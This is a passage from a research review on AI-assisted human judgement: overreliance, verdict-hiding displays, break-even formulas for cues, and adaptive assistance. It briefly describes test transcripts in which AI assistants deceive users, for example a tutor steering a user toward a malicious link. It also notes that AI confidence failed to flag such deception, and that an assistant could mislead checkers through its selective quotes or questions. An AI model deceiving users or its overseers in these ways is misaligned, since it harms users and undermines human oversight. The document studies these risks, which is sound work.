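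Hiding the verdict doesn't make the help neutral, because the AI chose the quotes and the researchers took them from a run that had reached the AI's final verdict. Raters can often guess the verdict from the quotes. This is harmless if the quotes fairly represent what the search found, but an assistant that picked only quotes supporting a false conclusion could mislead people without stating that conclusion. The search results give some protection, because raters can see what else the AI found.

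The best display also depends on which sentences people are checking. At the rates in the table, people would do better with the reasoning and verdict than with evidence alone if the AI were right about more than roughly 74% of those sentences. But when the AI was very confident, it was more accurate than people with any of these kinds of help, so there was little reason to have people check those sentences.

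All nine kinds of help made raters slower. Raters took longest when they saw only search results, perhaps because they had more to read and no selected quotes to guide them.

Extra pay did not solve the problem. Jain and colleagues repeated three of the conditions with a bonus that doubled raters' hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. On items the AI got wrong, raters working without its help were right 67.1% of the time with the bonus and 61.4% without it. But even with the bonus, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right only about 40% of the time. Higher pay did reduce overreliance in the maze experiments, but the errors there were paths blocked by a wall, which are much easier to spot than a mistake in a plausible argument.

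### Why shared mistakes matter more when people vote

Developers often collect several ratings of the same item and use the majority vote. This works well if raters make different mistakes, but an AI assistant can lead them all to make the same one.

Suppose five people independently judge a sentence on which the AI is wrong. If each has a 64% chance of being right, as in the evidence group, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, as when people see the AI's reasoning and verdict, the majority will be right only about 41% of the time. Voting therefore widens the gap from 19 percentage points to about 34. Real sentences vary in difficulty, so the true figures would differ, but adding raters doesn't help when most of them are wrong.

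Jain and colleagues tested the evidence display again with 264 people to collect enough ratings for a majority vote. Individual accuracy on the 280 sentences was 75.1%, and the majority vote's accuracy was 84.5%. Using the majority vote for these sentences and the AI's verdicts for the others gave a total accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the voters had no help. The AI alone scored 87.7%, so this is a clear case of complementarity on a task where the AI was better than people overall.

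### The benefit disappears with practice

The gain from 89.3% to 91.3% probably overstates the value of the evidence. The unassisted votes came from the first round of the study. The 91.3% came from a later run open to all previous participants, so many of its raters may have had more practice.

In a third round, individual raters from the same pool were right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences without AI help, up from 67.3% in the second round. Using their majority vote on those sentences gave a total accuracy of 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence. So about half of the original two-point gain may have come from better raters. This estimate is uncertain because the third round also had fewer ratings per sentence, which makes a majority vote less reliable.

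Showing these raters evidence no longer made a significant difference to their individual accuracy. The full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, significantly reduced it, from 74.1% to 70.0%. A developer who tested the full display only on new raters would have found it harmless overall, and could have kept using it after it began to lower accuracy.

Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, including practice on other teams' fact-checking tasks. But they didn't assign some people to practise and others not to, so the improvement may have come from less accurate raters dropping out. Either way, the assistant was less useful to better raters.

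### Showing the two likeliest answers

Another way to play down the AI's verdict is to show it beside an alternative. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this on a wider range of problems, using 1,886 items from nine sources. The items included factual questions, graduate-level science, questions about long stories, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user.

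The AI, GPT-5-mini, was much better than the crowd workers at most of these tasks. It was right on 68.9% of the 952 items in the main test, compared with 49.9% for the workers' majority vote. The workers were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. The best way of dividing the work between them had an accuracy of 69.3%, hardly better than the AI alone.

Xu and colleagues then showed people the AI's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation, on items where its confidence was low. The table covers the 122 test items:

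| | No help | Two likeliest answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 items) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| AI wrong (76 items) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points |
| All | 28.4% | 38.3% | +9.9 points |

The AI alone scored 37.7% on these items. The gain was significant where the AI was right (p = 0.006) but not where it was wrong (p = 0.213). Xu and colleagues conclude that people relied on the AI too much. When the AI was wrong, people adopted its suggestion 61.0% of the time. They were right in 22.0% of those cases and in 28.9% of the cases where they rejected it.

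This is weaker evidence of harm than Jain and colleagues found. People were no less accurate with the two answers than without them, even when the AI was wrong. A rough calculation from the reported uncertainty suggests that the difference between the two gains could be due to chance. But the two answers did little to help people correct the AI, which is what a developer would want them to do.

The help also seems to have made people's mistakes more alike. Individual accuracy was 28.4% without help and 38.3% with the two answers, while majority-vote accuracy rose only from 35.2% to 38.5%. The apparent benefit of the help was therefore about two thirds smaller for the majority vote than for individuals.

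Some people seem to have fixed on the first answer in the list and overlooked a correct one in second place. Shuffling the answers might prevent this. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, showed people three candidate answers in random order without saying which one the AI preferred, but this didn't solve the problem. In cases from two of the test sets where the AI's preferred answer was wrong and another candidate was right, only 11% and 16% of the people who chose a candidate picked the right one. Choosing at random would have done better, so the preferred answer was probably persuasive even without a label.

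### When confidence doesn't identify the errors

The division of labour in the fact-checking study worked because the AI was usually less confident when it was wrong, which isn't true of every task. Xu and colleagues tested 39 measures of the AI's confidence on 306 transcripts, where the task was to judge whether an assistant was behaving suspiciously. All 39 had discrimination scores close to 0.5, no better than chance. The AI was wrong on nearly a quarter of the transcripts, and none of the measures was useful for deciding which ones to send to a person.

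In some sets, people and the AI made different mistakes. In one, people noticed when an assistant manipulated a user into giving away a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed suspicious links. Xu and colleagues suggest using such differences to decide who should judge what. Shi and colleagues tested a version of this idea by having a language model read each question and send it to a person or an AI. Across eight datasets, this was about one point less accurate than using the AI alone.

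Another approach is to give the human checker only part of a problem. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break each item into smaller questions, pass the ones it was unsure about to a person, and combine the answers. This helped with factual questions that needed several separate look-ups, but on the low-confidence deception items, every final answer was wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor talked about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini broke this transcript into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was acting suspiciously. There were only 17 deception items, but the failure shows how an AI can mislead a human checker through its choice of questions, even without giving a verdict.

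### Does hiding the verdict help outside fact-checking?

Shi and colleagues ran the largest recent test of AI help on safety-related judgements, with 3,957 items and 416 raters. The items included false statements by AI models, plans that could cause harm, and biased answers. Raters had no help, saw the three candidate answers from a Claude Sonnet model, or worked through smaller questions with a Gemini model. The table shows the accuracy of majority votes:

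| | No help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| **Three candidate answers** | | |
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| **Smaller questions** | | |
| All items | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but raters became about two fifths less able to correct the AI. When they judged detailed plans for AI agents, they recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with the candidate answers and 84.9% with the smaller questions.

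Raters with and without help took part in separate studies, and the researchers can't show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The assistants also couldn't search the web, which made them less useful on factual questions. Accuracy on one factual test fell by 26.3 points with the candidate answers. Even so, the losses on the AI's errors are much larger than any that Xu and colleagues found. One reason may be that they tested only low-confidence items, where people without help were already wrong about four times in five.

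Shi and colleagues call showing evidence without a verdict a promising next step, but they didn't test it, so support for it still comes mainly from fact-checking. Fact-checking suits this approach unusually well because a short quote can often settle whether a sentence is true, and most people can understand the quote. A logic puzzle has no such quote, and a passage from a chemistry paper won't help a rater who can't follow it.

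Tasks that involve long documents are closer to fact-checking. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students reviewed debt cases in which the defendant had not responded. They had to decide whether each file, about 55 pages long, met seven legal requirements. Randomly chosen students saw an AI's verdict on each requirement, with an explanation and linked quotes from the file.

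Students with this help were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and about 26% faster. For example, they were 95% accurate when checking whether the documents supported the balance owed, compared with 86% for students without help. They accepted some of the AI's wrong verdicts in cases that students without help got right, but they caught most of its mistakes.

A visible verdict can therefore do more good than harm when the evidence beside it is easy to understand. The AI was also right 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement, so its verdicts could rarely have misled anyone. No group saw the quotes without the verdicts, so it is unclear whether hiding the verdicts would have prevented the remaining errors or just slowed the students down.

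People may lose interest in the AI's verdict when they have good evidence. In early sessions of their fact-checking study, Warren and colleagues noticed that participants often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers had to change the task and add a time limit to get people to consider its output. In the final experiment, participants who trusted the AI more reported using the documents less, so designers can't count on the most trusting users to look at the evidence.

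When people check for deception, the evidence is the transcript itself. Xu and colleagues suggest showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted, which keeps the context that their smaller questions lost. But the highlights reveal much of the AI's verdict. If the AI misses the deception and highlights nothing, people could also be falsely reassured.

Someone also has to choose what the checker sees when an AI agent carries out a long task by itself, because a complete record of its actions may be too long to read. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident in their decisions, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

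## When does a cue that catches more errors still lower total accuracy?

In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the best display depended on how often the AI was right. Many cues likewise raise total accuracy at some levels of AI accuracy and lower it at others, and the formula for total accuracy shows where the change occurs.

Suppose a cue makes people reject more wrong answers (the gain) but also more right ones (the loss). If the AI is right a share p of the time, then:

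change in total accuracy = (1 − p) × gain − p × loss

The two terms cancel out at the break-even point:

p = gain / (gain + loss)

If the AI is right more often than this, the cue lowers total accuracy even though people accept fewer errors.

### The break-even point for links

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding links to a bare answer had no break-even point. But chatbots usually include explanations with their answers, so a more realistic choice is between links with an explanation and links without one.

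With links alone, people rejected 31.8% of the wrong answers, compared with 23.1% when there was also an explanation. That is a gain of 8.7 points. They also accepted 73.4% of the right answers instead of 79.9%, a loss of 6.5 points. The break-even point is therefore:

8.7 / (8.7 + 6.5) = 0.57

Links alone give higher total accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the totals would be:

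links alone: 0.9 × 73.4% + 0.1 × 31.8% = 69.2%

links and explanation: 0.9 × 79.9% + 0.1 × 23.1% = 74.2%

The same calculation gives the rest of this table:

| Shown with the answer | AI right 50% | AI right 70% | AI right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.5% | 53.6% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 47.7% | 59.9% | 72.1% |
| Links | 52.6% | 60.9% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and links | 51.5% | 62.9% | 74.2% |
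| (Accepting every answer) | 50% | 70% | 90% |

An explanation alone gives higher total accuracy than links alone once the AI is right more than about 75% of the time, even though people caught far fewer errors with the explanation. With a 90% accurate AI, people would do far better by accepting every answer without reading it than by using any of the four displays.

### Would people behave the same way with a better AI?

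The 90% column is only a rough guide, because people would probably treat a mostly reliable AI differently from one that was wrong half the time. They would presumably also accept more of its correct answers on ordinary questions than on the hard ones Kim and colleagues chose. In the face-matching experiments by Kokje and colleagues, where the AI was right 92.5% of the time, people's final answers matched about 94% of its correct verdicts.

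People who learned that an AI was usually right might also check it less and accept more of its errors. The errors could be harder to spot, since a better AI would make fewer obvious ones. Both effects could change how much accuracy a cue gains and loses, which would shift the break-even point.

Even for the original experiment, the break-even point is too imprecise for a designer to rely on. Each percentage comes from about 308 answers, so the gain and the loss could each easily be off by three or four points. If both are off by that much in opposite directions, the break-even point could be anywhere from about 34% to 80%. The five-point difference between the two displays at 90% could also be due to chance.

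### The same trade-off with other cues

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three interventions in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. They first answered alone, then saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o and answered again.

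One group saw the plain advice. A second group also saw a sentence reminding them to verify it. A third saw probability highlighting, and the last group saw advice that supported an answer without stating it. In the jar task, this advice was a partial explanation that left out the final step of the calculation.

The table covers the logic questions and includes only cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's:

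| Advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer left unstated | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and unstated answers significantly reduced switching to wrong advice. They also seem to have reduced switching to right advice, though those drops could be due to chance. None of the interventions differed significantly from plain advice in final accuracy.

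Rejecting wrong advice improves accuracy only if the person's own answer is right, and participants' first answers were right only 36% of the time. Highlighting reduced switching to wrong advice by 18 points, which would raise accuracy by only about 6.5 points when the advice was wrong. It also reduced switching to right advice by 14 points among the 64% who had started with a wrong answer, which would lower accuracy by about 9 points when the advice was right. Highlighting would therefore lower total accuracy if the advice was right more than about 42% of the time, or about 57% for unstated answers. These estimates are rough because they assume that people with right and wrong first answers were equally likely to resist bad advice.

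The reminder was the only intervention that significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice, and it did so only on the logic questions, of which there were just two. Bo and colleagues also acknowledge that people may stop noticing a fixed reminder.

The jar task gives some of the clearest evidence that partial explanations can cause underreliance. When the advice would have improved their estimate, 91% of people moved at least slightly towards it if they saw the full calculation, compared with 67% if the last step was missing. When the advice would not have helped, the figures were 85% and 57%. Both drops were significant. At these rates, leaving out the last step prevents more bad adjustments than good ones only if the advice would improve less than about 54% of the estimates it disagrees with. When the researchers counted only larger adjustments,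 the drop in following good advice was no longer significant. They suggest that some people didn't think doing the missing sum was worth the effort.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

To allow for mistakes with different costs, let k be the cost of accepting a wrong answer divided by the cost of rejecting a right one. Links alone are then better than links with an explanation if:

(1 − p) × 8.7 × k > p × 6.5

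Rearranging gives:

k > 0.75 × p / (1 − p)

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the number of right answers the AI gives for every wrong one, so the threshold rises quickly as the AI improves:

| AI accuracy | Right answers per wrong answer | Links alone are better if k is above |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 9 | 6.7 |
| 95% | 19 | 14 |
| 99% | 99 | 74 |

Suppose someone asks whether a painkiller is safe to take with a blood thinner. If the AI wrongly says yes and the person believes it, they could bleed dangerously. If they reject a correct yes, they might lose ten minutes calling a pharmacist. Here k is probably in the hundreds, so links alone would be better at any accuracy in the table. In a pub quiz, believing a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one both lose a point, so k is 1, and with a 90% accurate AI the explanation should stay.

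Even the better of two displays may leave people doing worse than a blanket rule of accepting or rejecting every answer. With a 90% accurate AI and the rates from Kim and colleagues' experiment, people using links alone would do better than people who accepted everything only if k were above about 7.5, and better than people who rejected everything only if k were below about 9.7. The range is narrow because links left people only slightly able to tell right answers from wrong ones. For the painkiller question, the sensible rule is to call the pharmacist whatever the interface shows.

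The harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting an answer also depends on what the AI recommends. If it correctly tells a patient to go to hospital at once, rejecting the advice could be fatal. Bo and colleagues point out that accepting AI errors can do extreme damage in medicine and law, while heavy reliance in education can stop people from developing skills. They also suggest that avoiding underreliance may matter more as AI systems become more capable than people.

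### How often are current assistants wrong?

There is no single error rate for current assistants, because studies count different things:

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) | 12,600 answers to questions about recent news | 88.1% correct on average, with the top four models above 90% |
| The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* | AI answers in Google search | About 90% correct |
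| *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) | 12,681 factual claims in conversations meant to persuade people | 95.7% rated accurate |
| OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* | Replies in real ChatGPT conversations | 4.8% contained a major error with GPT-5's reasoning model, 11.6% with its faster model |

Only the last row comes from ordinary conversations, and it describes models from 2025. In the news study, Gemini 3 Flash made an error on about one question in 22 and GPT-5 on about one in seven. By the formula above, links alone would be better for GPT-5 if k were above about 4.5, and for Gemini 3 Flash if k were above about 16.

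Even when a high share of claims are accurate, the share of conversations without errors can be lower. In the persuasion study, about a quarter of the conversations contained at least one claim that did not pass as accurate. Many of the failing claims were borderline, though, with slightly more than half scoring exactly at the cut-off.

Error rates are also falling. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that a new ChatGPT model made about 60% fewer factual errors than the previous one on three sets of difficult prompts. OpenAI warns that these prompts don't reflect ordinary use. But if the same reduction applied to an AI with a 10% error rate, the rate would fall to 4%, and the threshold for k would rise from 6.7 to about 18. A cue that raises total accuracy today could therefore lower it as models improve.

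The Decoder reports that for 56% of the correct answers in the Google study, the linked pages did not fully support what the answer said, up from 37% with an earlier model. Oumi, the company that ran the analysis, used AI models to judge both correctness and support, and checked a sample by hand to account for the models' error rate. With links this poor, the loss could be larger than in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

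### Showing a cue only when it helps

A system could decide whether to show a cautionary cue for each question separately. It could apply the formula using the model's confidence as an estimate of p, and add the cue only when that estimate is below the break-even point.

Removing explanations only from the answers where an AI is least confident would mostly avoid harm rather than produce large gains. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time overall, but only half the time on the tenth of questions where it is least confident. Removing the explanation from every answer would lower total accuracy by about five points. Removing it only from the doubtful tenth would raise accuracy on those questions by 1.1 points, or about 0.1 points overall. It wouldn't help with the half of the AI's errors that occur on questions where it seemed confident.

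A system can also adapt to the user. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with people with degrees, who answered science questions, and doctors, who made diagnoses from lists of symptoms. On each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

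When doctors disagreed with the AI, their trust strongly predicted whether they accepted its diagnosis. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers therefore had the AI give reasons for its answer (supporting explanations) when trust was 4 or below, and reasons it might be wrong (counter-explanations) when trust was 9 or 10. When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced inappropriate reliance by 9% to 38% and improved accuracy by 10% to 19%. When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced inappropriate reliance by 19% to 36% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. Always showing the explanations was less effective, and always showing supporting ones made the doctors less accurate.

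These figures cover only moments when trust was very low or very high and the person's first answer differed from the AI's, so the improvement over all decisions was smaller. The comparison is also weakened because an explanation early in the session could affect later trust. The low-trust moments in one group may therefore have involved different kinds of people and problems from those in another.

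Srinivasan and Thomason also tested the idea with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 people in each group:

| | Same display throughout | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final answers correct when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

In this version, the model generated ten lines of reasoning for each question, and users saw a counter-explanation only if at least one of the ten reached the other answer. This condition may have made the counter-explanation a more informative warning than one based on trust alone.

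The simulated AI was right only 64% or 71% of the time, close to what people managed alone, so high trust in it was often a mistake. The researchers acknowledge that high trust may be reasonable when the AI is much more accurate than the user. If an AI were right 95% of the time, 19 out of 20 counter-explanations shown to a trusting user would be arguments against a right answer. The researchers' measure of inappropriate reliance adds the rates of overreliance and underreliance, which gives them equal weight. They suggest weighting the two differently when one has worse consequences, for example when a company could be liable for AI errors that doctors accept.

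### Adapting to time pressure

A cue that slows people down has another drawback when they are in a hurry. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had 316 people choose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to the aliens' symptoms. The AI suggested the best medicine about 60% of the time and an acceptable but weaker one about 20% of the time. Some participants saw the suggestion at once, and others had to answer before seeing it. Half the participants had timers on the screen.

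| | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Accepted a wrong or weaker suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No timer** | | | |
| Suggestion at once | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Answer first | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| **Timer** | | | |
| Suggestion at once | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Answer first | 76% | 55 | 44% |

With a timer, answering before seeing the AI's suggestion reduced overreliance by 15 points but did not significantly change accuracy, and it took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. At these average speeds, someone working for 20 minutes would finish about 29 puzzles with immediate suggestions and 22 when answering first. If a weaker medicine counts as half right, they would make about 22 correct decisions with immediate suggestions and 17 when answering first. In an emergency room with patients waiting, answering first could therefore lead staff to accept fewer AI errors but leave fewer patients with the right treatment.

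The extra time may be worthwhile for some people and questions. Another group saw a random mix of puzzles with immediate suggestions, puzzles they answered before seeing a suggestion, and puzzles with no AI help. The researchers split participants into halves by how often they accepted bad suggestions. On hard puzzles with a timer, the half that accepted more scored 55% with immediate suggestions and 70% when they answered first. The other half did about equally well either way and were faster with immediate suggestions. A system could therefore ask people to answer first only if they often accept bad suggestions, and only on hard puzzles. These results are exploratory and come from a small part of the sample, and Swaroop and colleagues did not test such a system in this study.

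### What the system has to know

To adapt well, a system needs to estimate how likely its answer is to be wrong, how likely the user is to accept a wrong answer, and how the cue would change that likelihood. The second is hard to estimate because software can record when a user agrees with the AI, but not whether the AI was right. To measure overreliance, the system needs some questions with known answers, including some that the AI gets wrong.

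Personality questionnaires don't seem to be a good substitute. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who overrelied in the first half of a session tended to overrely in the second, but none of the personality traits they measured, including need for cognition, significantly predicted overreliance. Even past behaviour may mislead when conditions change. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, overreliance in a first block without a timer did not predict overreliance in the later blocks, most of which had one.

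Trust is also hard to infer. Few people would rate their trust after every answer, so Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate it from records of how often the AI and the user had been right. None of their five methods had an F1 score above 0.5 at detecting very high or very low trust. A method would score 0.5 if, for example, half the cases it flagged were real and it flagged half of all real cases. If a system wrongly classified a sceptical user as trusting, it would show them reasons to doubt an AI they already doubted too much. The methods also needed the right answer after every question, which a chatbot usually doesn't have.

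*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that when a chatbot was wrong, people who trusted it more were less likely to find the right answer, while people who knew more about chatbots were more likely to. A user with high trust may therefore not need a warning if they also know chatbots well. Asking people how sure they are could also give a misleading picture of which users need a warning. On Bo and colleagues' logic questions, people's confidence rose more after they chose wrongly whether to follow the AI than after they chose correctly.

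Adapting the display can change how people behave. Without a timer, participants in Swaroop and colleagues' mixed group accepted more bad suggestions when they saw the AI's answer immediately than people who saw every answer that way. *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) later found signs that people learn different strategies depending on the kind of help they have seen before. A system that measured someone's habits with one display could therefore misjudge how they would respond to another.
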